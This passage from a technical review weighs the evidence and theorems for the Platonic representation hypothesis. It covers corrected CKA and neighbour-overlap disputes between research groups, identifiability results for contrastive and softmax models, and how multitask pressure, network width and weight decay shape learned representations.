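Shi and colleagues object that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend, because the highest score in a shuffled run may come from a different pair of layers than the highest real score. In an invented example, one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.20, and a second pair has a CKA of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.50. Corrected with its own threshold, the 0.60 would become 0.50. But the best shuffled score will usually come from the second pair, which raises the threshold for the maximum to about 0.50 and lowers the corrected score to 0.20.

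This correction would flatten a trend if larger models had layers with higher chance levels. Shi and colleagues show that the chance level of the maximum rises with effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary substantially. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict this drop from features of individual models, without measuring agreement between models. When they fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend kept its original direction after correction.

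The bias-corrected CKA in the table fits this objection. Its formula had already removed most of the effect of width, yet the shuffling correction still lowered its correlation from 0.65 to −0.01, so something other than width must have caused most of that drop. However, LLaMA-1 came in only four sizes, so a correlation within the family depends on very few distinct language models. A trend that keeps its direction may also be much weaker than before. The shuffling test is still a sound way to decide whether the best score beats chance. The corrected scores are less reliable for ranking models of different sizes, which is why Shi and colleagues leave the question of global convergence open.

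### What happens on larger test sets

Koepke and colleagues questioned the evidence from neighbour overlap, which still held after the shuffling correction. They kept the original 1,024 pictures and captions as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections, one with a million pairs from Wikipedia and another with 15 million from the web. The neighbours found there were much closer. The average similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbour, measured by the cosine of the angle between their DINOv2 vectors, rose from 0.80 among 1,024 pictures to 0.91 among a million. For captions it rose from 0.50 to 0.76.

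The models' nearest neighbours overlapped less in larger collections, where those neighbours were closer. Between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the overlap fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million when ten neighbours were compared, and from 0.058 to 0.001 when only one was. In a small collection, both models may match one car with another because there are few cars. In a large one, the vision model may match it with a car photographed from the same angle, and the language model with a caption about the same make of car, so the overlap is zero even though both matches are reasonable.

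An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level, which for ten neighbours among 15 million is about 0.0000007. Koepke and colleagues put the ratio at roughly 800, which matches the chance level for one million. They argue that the ratio is irrelevant, because identical representations would agree at every scale. They also note that most of the surviving matches they looked at were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as slightly different crops of one photograph.

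The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection. Huh and colleagues used about that proportion, with ten neighbours out of 1,024. The trend with capability also depended on the number of neighbours. Among a million pairs, stronger language models had no clear advantage with ten neighbours, but the trend returned with 10,000. Koepke and colleagues conclude that both the original finding and the "local" agreement that survived the shuffling correction concern coarse categories.

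Shi and colleagues reply that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale. For any input, the tenth-nearest neighbour marks a boundary, and the overlap falls when inputs inside the boundary in one model are outside it in the other. As the collection grows, the boundary moves inwards, and the score depends on ever smaller differences in distance. Scores on 1,024 and 15 million items with the same $k$ therefore measure similarity at different scales. In their own tests, including one they registered in advance, Shi and colleagues found, as Koepke and colleagues had, that the overlap is nearly stable when $k$ stays in proportion to the collection.

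Scale can't be the whole explanation, because it also changed for the pairs of models that handle the same kind of data, and their scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Shi and colleagues conjecture that as a collection grows and $k$ stays fixed, the overlap should approach 1 if the two models differ only by a local rescaling of distances, and some value between 0 and 1 if they are related in another smooth way. It should approach 0 if one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. This may well happen with pictures and captions, since two almost identical captions can describe photographs that look quite different. If the conjecture is right, a fall towards zero does reflect a difference between the models.

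The two groups disagree less than their papers suggest. On either account, there is good evidence that language and vision models group items in broadly similar ways, but little evidence that the finer details of those groupings match.

### Newer models and less tidy data

The 2024 study implied that overlap should keep rising as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues checked this with 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs. They fitted a straight line to the models from the original study and used it to predict the overlap of newer ones. They counted a model as newer if it beat Llama-3-70B on at least one benchmark. They report the quality of the prediction as $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for one only as good as always guessing the newer models' average, and negative for anything worse.

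The answer depended on how Koepke and colleagues measured language skill. $R^2$ was 0.30 for HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and 0.49 for predicting Wikipedia text, so the old trend partly continued. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, it was between −1.75 and −0.58, because the newer models scored much better without a matching rise in overlap. The result was no better when they left out models with the extra training behind recent reasoning models, with $R^2$ between −5.11 and −1.34. This suggests that the break in the trend did not arise only because such training improved models' answers without changing how they represent captions.

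The overlap levelled off against all four sizes of DINOv2, but these comparisons included no other kind of vision model, and a stronger one might have raised it. All five studies also need access to a model's internal activations. The developers of the most capable commercial models do not release these, so premise 2 remains untested on the models that matter most for forecasting.

The original data also paired each picture with exactly one caption, although many captions can fit a picture and many pictures can fit a caption. Koepke and colleagues therefore used a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real image and 12 generated images for each text prompt. As they added captions or images on one side only, the standard overlap score fell, even when they counted any caption of the right image as a match. In the denser collection, an image's nearest neighbours were often other images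 generated from the same prompt, which had no counterpart among the texts. They treat the fall as a sign of a flaw in the measure rather than of disagreement between the models. A version of the score that adapts the number of neighbours to the local density stayed stable.

### Coarse and fine agreement

To find out what the two kinds of model have in common, Koepke and colleagues generated detailed captions for labelled photographs from ImageNet. They compared the order of distances using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each model and calculates the rank correlation between the two lists.

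Two vision models from the same family reached about 0.95 on this measure, and two from different families about 0.82. Agreement between vision and language models was 51–58% as high as agreement among vision models. By CKA, which depends mostly on the few directions in which the data vary most, the figure was 83–92%. With each representation reduced to its three main patterns of variation, the correlation between vision and language models was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 as the remaining patterns were restored. Those patterns were not noise, because restoring them kept bringing each model's reduced representation closer to its full version.

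In this experiment, longer captions increased the agreement at first, as Huh and colleagues had found, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Missing detail in the captions therefore explains some of the gap, but apparently not most of it.

Koepke and colleagues summarise their results as agreement on categories and disagreement on the finer arrangement within them, but their numbers don't fit this summary exactly. Within single categories, agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the level among vision models, so the two kinds of model agree a good deal about differences among, say, pictures of one breed of dog. Between category averages, the correlation was 0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. The shortfall was largest when all distances were ranked together, where agreement was 51–58% of the level among vision models.

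### Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are

You and colleagues thought that the contrast between local and global agreement mixed up two questions. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. If agreement remains after the correction on one measure but not the other, either difference could be the reason. They added the two missing combinations, a global measure that ignores distances and a local one that includes them.

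For the global measure, You and colleagues used the minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links that joins all $n$ inputs into one network with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. By chance it would be about $2/n$, or 0.002 for 1,024 inputs. After the shuffling correction, this score also rose with model size. Across the 204 pairs, its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. They concluded that agreement on which inputs are related extends to the global scale.

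Shi and colleagues found that the two scores mostly measure the same thing, which could explain such a high correlation. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, because adding a missing link of this kind and removing a longer one would give a shorter tree. In the pairs studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict, but they showed no established trend with model size. The spanning tree therefore adds some evidence for premise 1 at a larger scale and very little for premise 2.

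To bring in distances, You and colleagues kept the shared neighbours and shared tree links but gave each one a weight between 0 and 1, according to how closely the two models agreed on its length. With $\tilde D$ for a distance divided by a typical large distance in the same model, the weight is

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_A - \log \tilde D_B|}{t}\right),$$

where a smaller $t$ makes the test stricter. If one model's distance is 10% longer than the other's, the weight is 0.91 for $t = 1$, 0.39 for $t = 0.1$ and less than 0.0001 for $t = 0.01$.

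At these three settings, the local score kept on average 86%, 39% and 6% of its value without weights, and the global score kept 83%, 35% and 6%. A stricter test must lower the score, so the decline alone proves little. More importantly, both scores also rose less steeply with model size as the test became stricter, and You and colleagues found the same in 143 pairs of video and text models. The local and global results differed clearly only at still stricter settings. At $t = 0.001$, all 204 pairs of image and text models scored significantly above chance locally, but only 85% did globally. At $t = 0.0001$, the shares were 90% locally and 40% globally.

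The figures for the two milder settings correspond very roughly to a difference of 10 to 17 per cent in the distances between shared neighbours. The geometries are therefore not identical or nearly identical, but they may be close enough for some uses. However, distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway, which makes moderate agreement easier to reach.

### What the disputants agree on

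Researchers on both sides accept that language and vision models are more alike than chance would make them, but no one has shown that the models are approaching the same representation. The researchers also mostly agree on the measurements. Raw CKA scores are not comparable across models of different widths. Neighbour overlap on the original test set rises with language skill among the models from 2024, and it holds up on larger sets if the number of neighbours grows in proportion. Models agree less on the exact distances between items than on which items are neighbours.

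The main dispute is over global convergence. Gröger and colleagues find little evidence of it once they correct for chance, while Shi and colleagues think the correction may hide it. Researchers could settle this by choosing the layers before looking at the scores and repeating the comparison on many more model families. It is also unclear how much of the collapse on large test sets comes from the finer scale and how much from differences between pictures and text. Comparing model pairs of the same kind with pairs of different kinds at matched scales, using the most informative captions possible, would help separate the two.

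For premise 2, the most important open question is whether the rise in similarity has already ended. The results for newer language models suggest that it has levelled off on tests of reasoning, but they rest on only one family of vision models. If the levelling off is real, there are two possible explanations. The models may have reached the limit of what a picture and its caption have in common, in which case the Platonic hypothesis could still be true of models that receive the same information. Or there may be many good ways to arrange the finer details, so that further improvement would not lead models to the same one. Similarity scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because the second depends on how many best representations a task allows.

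## When a task has only one best representation

Researchers have proved several theorems about how many best representations a task allows. Some show that there is only one, apart from harmless differences such as rotation, while others show that there are many. The results differ mostly because the theorems assume different training objectives. Premise 3 therefore has no general proof or refutation and needs a separate check for each kind of training.

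### A best score, a best function and a best representation

The lowest achievable loss is a single number, so it is always unique, but many different networks may achieve it.

The function a network computes is the output it gives for every possible input, and whether there is only one best function depends on the loss. Language models usually minimise cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. With unlimited data, this average is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies in every context, so there is one best function. If the loss only counted wrong guesses, there would be many best functions, because a model that gave the most likely word 51% would do as well as one that gave it 99%.

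Even if a task has only one best function, networks can compute it using different internal representations. Suppose a layer in one network stores the temperature of a room as $t$, and the same layer in another network stores it as $t^3$. Later layers can take the cube root, so both networks can give the same outputs and have the same loss. But a temperature's nearest neighbour can differ between the two layers. Among temperatures of 0, 1 and 1.9 degrees, the nearest to 1 is 1.9 in the first layer but 0 in the second, where the stored values are 0, 1 and about 6.9.

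Anyone claiming that there is one best representation therefore has to specify the objective, the layer and which differences to ignore. Mathematicians call a representation identifiable if all optimal solutions agree up to a stated family of transformations, such as rotations. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) distinguishes this agreement between trained networks from the stronger property that the learned representation also matches the hidden variables that generated the data. Premise 3 requires only the agreement between networks.

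### What a contrastive learner is aiming at

Huh and colleagues supported premise 3 with a derivation for one family of objectives. They treat the world as a sequence of separate events and assume we can observe each one with a camera, in words or in some other way. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from random pairs.

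Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that a real pair consists of $a$ and $b$, and $P(a)$ the probability of $a$ on its own. A share $\pi$ of the training pairs are real. The learner gives each pair the score $g = \langle f(a), f(b)\rangle$, the inner product of the two representations, and turns it into a probability $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ that the pair is real. The pair $(a,b)$ then contributes to the average loss

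$$-\pi P(a,b)\log \sigma(g) \;-\; (1-\pi)P(a)P(b)\log\big(1-\sigma(g)\big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $g$ to zero gives

$$g(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of $a$ and $b$. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if less often. The second term is the same for every pair. InfoNCE, a widely used contrastive loss in which the learner picks the real partner from a set of candidates, also leads to PMI plus a constant, but the loss does not determine the constant.

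This is a strong form of uniqueness, grade 2 of the six above, because inner products determine a representation up to rotation or reflection. The constant does not affect distances, since it cancels in the squared distance $K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$.

However, some tables of numbers can't be the inner products of any set of vectors. Huh and colleagues prove that an exact representation exists if different events occur together at nearly equal rates, no higher than chance, and each event is likely enough to recur close to itself. They admit this condition is somewhat strict, but it is sufficient, not necessary.

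Suppose every event produces exactly one photograph and one sentence, and different events never share either. Then two photographs occur together exactly as often as the events that produced them, and so do the two corresponding sentences. The PMI table is therefore the same for photographs, sentences and events, so the best representations of all three have the same distances between corresponding items.

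*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) makes a similar argument for joint-embedding predictive architectures, networks that learn by predicting the representation of one observation from that of another. If a view of the world, such as a photograph, loses no information about the world's states, it only relabels them, so finding the best encoder for the view is the same problem as finding the best encoder for the states. If all the best encoders for the states are rotations of one another, the best encoders for any two such views must also match up to rotation. This argument only extends uniqueness up to rotation from the states to their views, so uniqueness for the states has to come from the training objective.

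### Four events

A world with four events, A, B, C and D, is small enough to solve by hand. Each event has a probability of 0.25. A and B tend to occur together, and so do C and D. A real pair has a probability of 0.10 if both members belong to {A, B} or both belong to {C, D}, including an event paired with itself, and 0.025 otherwise. A random pair always has a probability of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The PMI is therefore

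$$\ln\frac{0.10}{0.0625} = \ln 1.6 \approx 0.47 \text{ within a group}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.025}{0.0625} = \ln 0.4 \approx -0.92 \text{ across groups}.$$

No vectors have exactly these inner products. The entries of a kernel always add up to the squared length of the sum of all the vectors, which can't be negative, and these 16 entries add up to −3.57. Adding $\ln 1.25 \approx 0.22$ to every entry brings the total to zero and changes the two values to $\ln 2$ and $-\ln 2$. (In the loss above, this constant corresponds to training on five real pairs for every four random ones.)

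Each event can now be represented by one number, $\sqrt{\ln 2} \approx 0.833$ for A and B and −0.833 for C and D. These values work because the product of two such numbers is $\ln 2$ if their signs match and $-\ln 2$ if they don't. Swapping the signs works equally well, and is the one-dimensional case of a reflection. A larger constant would add a second coordinate with the same value for all four events, so the distances between them would not change.

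A and B are different events, but they are represented by the same point because they occur alongside the same things equally often. The unique representation captures how often events occur together, so it can discard differences between events that don't affect those frequencies.

Now suppose photographs still show all four events, but the language has a single word, W, for both B and C. A and W occur together with a probability of 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125, which is what chance predicts (0.25 × 0.5), so their PMI is 0. The same is true of D and W. In the photograph model, A and B share one point, and C and D share another, 1.67 away. The language model has only one point for W, which is equally related to A and D. The kernels no longer match, and no rotation can make them match.

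The language model can't reach its optimum exactly either. Its PMI table implies that W is 0.69 from both A and D, while A and D are 1.67 apart. That is impossible for points in space, because the route from A to D through W would be shorter than the straight line between them. Adding a constant wouldn't change the distances. So one ambiguous word is enough to break both the match between the two views and the condition for an exact representation.

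Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only for lossless views. For other views they conjecture, so far without proof, that agreement rises to a ceiling set by the information the two views share and by the capacity of the models.

They also tested the idea on colours. They counted how often pixels of different colours appeared within four pixels of each other in small photographs, calculated the PMI and used it to place the colours in a three-dimensional space. The layout roughly matched both how people perceive differences between colours and how two language models arrange 20 colour words. One of these models learns by predicting hidden words, an objective the derivation does not cover. But colour is a favourable case, because it has few dimensions and both pictures and words convey it fairly well.

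### Models that choose among many answers

Most language models do not learn by contrasting pairs. A theorem by Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, covers a broad family of models that includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and ordinary image classifiers. Each of these models computes a vector $f(x)$ with $M$ units from its input $x$ and compares it with a vector $g(y)$ for each possible answer $y$, such as the next word or a category:

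$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}.$$

Suppose a second model, with vectors $f'$ and $g'$, always gives the same probabilities. The proof takes four steps:

1. Divide the probabilities of two answers, $y_0$ and $y_1$. The sum in the denominator cancels, so the logarithm of the ratio is $\big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big)^\top f(x)$.
2. Both models have the same ratio, so $\big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big)^\top f(x) = \big(g'(y_1) - g'(y_0)\big)^\top f'(x)$.
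3. Do this for $M$ different answers compared with $y_0$, and collect the differences between answer vectors as the columns of two square matrices, $L$ and $L'$. This gives $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$.
4. If both matrices are invertible, $f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top f(x)$. The same matrix converts one representation into the other for every input.

The representations are therefore the same up to an invertible linear map, which is grade 3. The proof requires only equal outputs, vectors of the same size and enough varied answers to make the matrices invertible, which takes at least $M + 1$ answers. It assumes nothing about training or architecture.

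This requirement gives the multitask scaling hypothesis an exact form. Each additional answer adds an equation that the representation of an input must satisfy. Some directions of the representation remain undetermined if there are too few answers. With $M + 1$ sufficiently varied answers, the representation is fixed up to a linear map, and further answers can't narrow it down.

GPT-2 easily has enough possible answers, because its vocabulary has about 50,000 word fragments and its final layer has at most 1,600 units. An image classifier with 1,000 categories and 2,048 final units has too few possible answers. Its categories give at most 999 independent differences, so at least 1,049 dimensions of the representation have no effect on the output, and two classifiers with identical outputs could use those dimensions in unrelated ways.

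Roeder and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two small language models that had two-dimensional representations. The two sets of points looked different, but a linear map fitted after training aligned them. They also report that representations came closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training.

The theorem does not explain the rise in neighbour overlap between models, because an invertible linear map can change which inputs are neighbours. It also applies only to the final representation, just before the comparison with the answers. Earlier layers could still differ nonlinearly, as $t$ and $t^3$ do.

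### When outputs are only nearly equal

Real models never give exactly equal probabilities, and small differences in output can hide large differences in representation. If the two models' log ratios differ by a vector of errors $e$, the last step of the proof becomes

$$f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top f(x) + (L'^\top)^{-1}e.$$

The extra term can be large for two reasons. If the matrix $L'$ is close to non-invertible, its inverse magnifies small errors. The errors can also be large even when the loss is almost optimal, because cross-entropy gives very little weight to rare words.

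Suppose a model has two final units and three possible words. The first unit is the log ratio of the second word's probability to the first word's, and the second unit is the log ratio of the third word's probability to the first word's. If the third word has a true probability of one in a million in every context and the first unit varies between −2 and 2, the second unit of a perfect model stays between about −12 and −14.

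Another model wrongly gives the third word a probability of one in a billion in an arbitrary half of the contexts. In those contexts its second unit is about 7 lower. Each error adds about 0.000006 to the cross-entropy, which is too little to matter in practice. But the errors split the representation into two distant groups, so an input's nearest neighbours depend mainly on whether the model made the error.

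Training may well avoid such arrangements, since a network would need a reason to treat similar contexts so differently. But any guarantee that it does must come from something other than the loss. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) develops a theory of near-identifiability, in which the best solutions need to agree only within a stated error. In its experiments, existing pretrained models were nearly identifiable. Independent component analysis, a method for finding statistically independent directions in the data, could also reduce the remaining linear differences to changes in the order and sign of the coordinates.

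Rare cases cause the same trouble for transducers, the abstract machines studied in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026). A transducer has hidden states. At each step it receives an action, produces an output and moves to its next state, with fixed probabilities. For example, a two-state transducer can alternate between outputs 0 and 1 under the action "continue", and repeat its current output under "stay". A four-state transducer can behave identically by keeping two copies of each state, and merging the copies turns it into the two-state one. Cifuentes asks whether all transducers with the same or nearly the same behaviour simplify to a common one in this way.

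With unrestricted transducers, some tasks have no single best representation. Cifuentes gives a simple behaviour whose different implementations have no common simplification, even one that introduces large errors. In a linear transducer, the state is a vector, and each combination of action and output applies a matrix to it. The smallest linear transducers for a given behaviour differ only by an invertible linear map. If the behaviour changes slightly, the smallest transducer changes in proportion, as long as the behaviour needs only finitely many dimensions.

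The remaining class is predictive transducers, whose states hold no information about the future beyond what past actions and outputs reveal. Each behaviour has a unique smallest predictive transducer, but a small change in behaviour can alter it greatly. For any $n$, Cifuentes constructs behaviours that differ from a given one by only $2^{-n}$ but whose smallest predictive transducers can't be matched to the original's with an error below one half. These behaviours differ greatly from the original after a history that almost never occurs. The smallest transducer is stable under a measure of difference that counts every possible history equally, however improbable. An ordinary training loss weights histories by how often they occur, so a low loss does not ensure closeness under that stricter measure.

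How much we can learn from this about neural networks depends on whether they contain such machines. Cifuentes cites experiments that found the predictive kind of structure inside transformers, but knows of none that looked for linear transducers and found them. The stability result also covers only the smallest linear transducers, and a large network may well have redundant parts.

### Objectives with many optima, and optima that differ

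Some objectives have infinitely many best representations even when the best function is unique. A linear autoencoder, for example, compresses its input with a matrix $E$ and reconstructs it with a matrix $W$, with no nonlinear step in between. Like any linear next layer, $W$ can undo any invertible map that $E$ applies. If $E$ triples the first of two features, $W$ can divide it by three, and the reconstruction stays the same.

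Weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises the sum of the squared weights, removes this freedom. Storing the first feature unchanged takes two weights of 1, with a penalty of $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. Tripling it and then dividing by three raises the penalty to $3^2 + (1/3)^2 \approx 9.1$. Shi and colleagues prove in general that, with weight decay, all the best representations of a given dataset have the same distances. Without weight decay, an idealised form of gradient descent preserves an imbalance between $E$ and $W$ that comes from the random initialisation, so two runs almost never reach a CKA of 1, however much data they have.

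Their experiments on linear autoencoders mostly supported this. Without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any sample size met the researchers' thresholds for matching neighbours, distances or CKA. With weight decay, pairs matched reliably at about 4,000 training examples or more. Even the mismatched runs kept the same subspace of the data, but they stretched it by different amounts.

Deep linear networks have the same freedom at every layer. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) point out that almost all of the lowest-loss solutions in their model do not match between networks. Their proof of perfect agreement relies on a side effect of the training algorithm, not on the loss alone.

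The prediction for the autoencoder partly failed when Shi and colleagues trained nonlinear networks to sort small pictures into ten categories. They compared the nine coordinates of the final representation that affect the choice of category. With weight decay and 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of networks matched in both distances and neighbours, as expected. They had predicted that neighbours would not match reliably without weight decay, but all 96 pairs still matched in their neighbours. Something other than weight decay evidently kept the neighbours alike, and the theorem does not identify it.

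Shi and colleagues also show that two objectives can each have a single best representation and still disagree. They compared InfoNCE with the spectral contrastive loss, which also trains a network to tell real pairs from random ones. InfoNCE makes inner products follow the logarithm of how much more often than chance two inputs occur together. The spectral loss makes them follow the ratio itself. In an idealised finite world with suitably balanced probabilities, and with all vectors scaled to length 1, a squared distance of $D$ under InfoNCE becomes

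$$2\left(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

under the spectral loss, where $t$ sets how strongly similarity affects which inputs occur together. With $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The larger one is still larger, but it is now 1.37 times the smaller one instead of twice as large. The two representations have the same order of distances and the same neighbours, but not the same geometry.

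The prediction held in computed solutions for this idealised world, but learners needed a great deal of data to agree on the exact order of distances. Among eight test inputs, no pair of learners agreed on the full order with up to about 270 million training examples, while 94 of 96 pairs did with about 17 billion. The prediction failed in nonlinear networks trained on 500,000 small pictures. All 64 pairs of an InfoNCE network and a spectral network disagreed even on which inputs were neighbours. The best order-preserving curve for converting one network's distances into the other's removed only about 15% of the mismatch left by a straight-line fit, compared with 100% in a control case built to follow the theorem.

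Existing vision and language models showed no sign of the pattern either. In a typical pair among the 136 compared, an order-preserving curve explained only about a thousandth or less of the mismatch beyond what a straight line explained. The differences between these models are therefore not mainly a smooth distortion of otherwise matching distances.

### Which real models come close to the assumptions

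Two language models come closest to meeting the conditions of the theorem by Roeder and colleagues when they have the same vocabulary, the same width and very similar predictions. If their training differs only in the random initialisation, it is reasonable to expect a linear match between their final representations, though this is least certain for directions that matter mainly for rare words. The theorem as stated does not cover models with different vocabularies or widths, or any layer before the last. The comparisons between vision and language models in the previous section took the best match over all layers, so the theorem supports little of that evidence.

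Contrastive image encoders that share an objective and a rule for forming pairs are the closest real counterpart to the derivation by Huh and colleagues. A real pair is often two altered copies of the same photograph, such as two crops. The researchers' choice of alterations therefore helps determine which representation is best, and networks trained with different alterations have different targets. Shi and colleagues show that in a finite dataset where the two copies of each photograph are each other's only real partners, InfoNCE has no optimum of the kind their theorem requires.

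Pairs such as DINOv2 and LLaMA, which did most to make the Platonic hypothesis well known, are furthest from the theorems' assumptions. Captions leave out information in the images, the two models have different objectives, and words that appear near each other in text need not correspond to things that appear near each other in pictures. None of these theorems implies that two such models have the same best representation. A proof for them would have to allow for the lost information and different objectives, and cover the intermediate layers where researchers measured the similarity.

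## Whether training leads different models to the same solution

Training could miss a task's single best representation, or it could settle on the same representation every time even when a task has many that are equally good. The second possibility would support the argument for convergence almost as well as a single best representation would. Huh and colleagues name three pressures that might cause it: the number of tasks a network has to perform, its size, and a preference for simple solutions. Each could narrow the range of functions that networks compute, the range of representations inside them, or both.

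Networks that share an architecture offer some direct support for premise 4. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that such networks, trained from different random initialisations, often end up in the same low-loss region of weight space once researchers reorder the units to match. Researchers can also merge some separately trained models into one that keeps some of each model's abilities. But the Platonic hypothesis also covers networks with different architectures, whose weights can't be matched up in this way.

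### Many tasks at once

A network that only has to tell cats from dogs could rely on ears, fur or the usual background. If it must also name the breed, estimate the animal's age and describe what it is doing, fewer representations will work. Huh and colleagues credit this idea to Cao and Yamins (2024), who call it the contravariance principle: the harder the goal, the fewer solutions it has. Predicting the next word may count as a very large set of tasks, since the word can depend on grammar, arithmetic or geography.

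Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, proved a precise version for one kind of task. A network receives a series of noisy observations of a hidden point $x^*$ with $D$ coordinates, such as the ripeness and size of a fruit. A fixed, possibly highly nonlinear function distorts the observations without losing information. The network then answers $N$ yes-or-no questions, each about which side of a boundary $c_i^\top x^* = b_i$ the point lies on. An optimal network gives the correct probability of "yes" for every question.

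Let $\mu$ be the average of the $t$ observations before the distortion, and $\sigma$ the size of the noise. If each $c_i$ has length 1 and the point is not near the edge of its range, the correct probability is

$$\hat Y_i = \Phi\left(\frac{c_i^\top \mu - b_i}{\sigma/\sqrt{t}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each probability therefore reveals how far $\mu$ is from one boundary. Suppose there are two coordinates and $\sigma/\sqrt{t}$ is 0.1. If the network gives a probability of 84% that $x_1$ is positive, $\mu$ must be one standard deviation past that boundary, so its first coordinate is 0.1. If it gives 50% that $x_1 + x_2$ is positive, $\mu$ lies exactly on the second boundary, so its second coordinate is −0.1. Two answers have fixed both coordinates.

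In general, the outputs are enough to recover $\mu$ if there are at least $D$ questions with sufficiently varied boundaries. The network computes its outputs from its internal state, so the state must contain $\mu$ too. If the last step is a weighted sum followed by an S-shaped function, as in many classifiers, a linear map can recover $\mu$ from the state almost exactly. With many more random questions than coordinates, the directions that encode different coordinates also become orthogonal. An imperfect network whose errors on the questions are independent still encodes $\mu$, with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

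The proof depends on noise, because without it an optimal network would answer every question with 0 or 1, and its outputs would show which side of each boundary the point was on but not how far away it was. In experiments, Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks and small transformers on such questions. Once there were at least as many questions as coordinates, a linear readout could recover the hidden point, even in regions it had not been fitted on.

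This is good evidence that many tasks can force different networks to represent the same quantities in a readable form. But the proof assumes the outputs are already optimal and shows only what the internal state must contain. Two optimal networks could both encode ripeness and size linearly, while one also encodes colour and the other the order of the observations. The same input could then have quite different nearest neighbours in each network. Many tasks directly limit which functions the networks can compute, but they limit the representations only as far as the outputs depend on them.

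Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems that must do well on many tasks. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may share very little, and each may do better with shortcuts that would be useless for other tasks.

### Larger networks

If the loss has a single best function and, as the capacity hypothesis predicts, larger networks are more likely to reach it, then networks' outputs should become more alike as the networks grow. It is less clear that their representations should also become more alike, because a larger network has more ways to compute the same function.

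Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study a two-layer linear network, $\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$, whose representation of an input is $h = W_1 x$. They describe every pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest training error, without assuming anything about how training gets there. The hidden layer has to keep the input directions that matter for the answer, though it can stretch and tilt them freely. It can also carry directions that vary in the training data but don't affect the answer, provided that the second layer can cancel them.

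These networks need spare hidden units to cancel irrelevant signals. If the hidden layer has only as many units as there are relevant directions, any irrelevant signal in it would reach the output and cause errors. A wider layer has room for such signals, so wider networks can differ in their representations in some ways that small ones cannot.

The same analysis shows that the multitask hypothesis has a limit like the one in Roeder and colleagues' theorem. Adding tasks can make irrelevant directions in the data relevant, but even when every direction is relevant, the best solutions can still differ by an invertible linear map.

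Braun and colleagues showed how much freedom this leaves using the task of assigning items to their places in a hierarchy. They chose a different set of optimal weights without training a new network. With these weights, the hidden representations of the items, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant, and the outputs were still perfect.

They did something similar with a nonlinear network of 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. They adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 digits, displayed as a picture, showed two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before, though its exact output probabilities could change. Other changes leave the outputs exactly the same, such as adding units whose outgoing weights are all zero, or replacing a unit with two copies that each have half its outgoing weights.

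The elephants prove that the outputs do not determine the representation, but they are not evidence that ordinary training produces anything so odd. Before it was altered, the digit network had learned, from small initial weights, an orderly representation that reflected the classes. Something other than the outputs must have led training to that solution.

### Which kinds of simplicity matter

Of the three pressures, only a preference for simple solutions can favour one network over another with the same outputs. Huh and colleagues say this preference comes from explicit methods, such as weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), and from deep networks' own bias towards simple fits. If this bias is stronger in larger networks, as they propose, it would counteract the extra freedom that size brings.

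Braun and colleagues examined which pressures actually narrow the representation in their linear networks. A network with one hidden unit is enough to see the difference. Let the output be $w_2 w_1 x$, and let the right answer be $x$, so that $w_1 w_2 = 1$. If noise $n$ affects the input, the output is

$$w_2 w_1 (x + n) = x + n,$$

however the network divides the work between the two weights. If independent noise with variance $s^2$ affects each weight instead, the expected squared error is

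$$\left(w_1^2 + w_2^2 + s^2\right)s^2 x^2.$$

This grows with $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the same sum that weight decay penalises. Noise in the weights therefore favours the same balanced solution, while noise in the input makes no difference.

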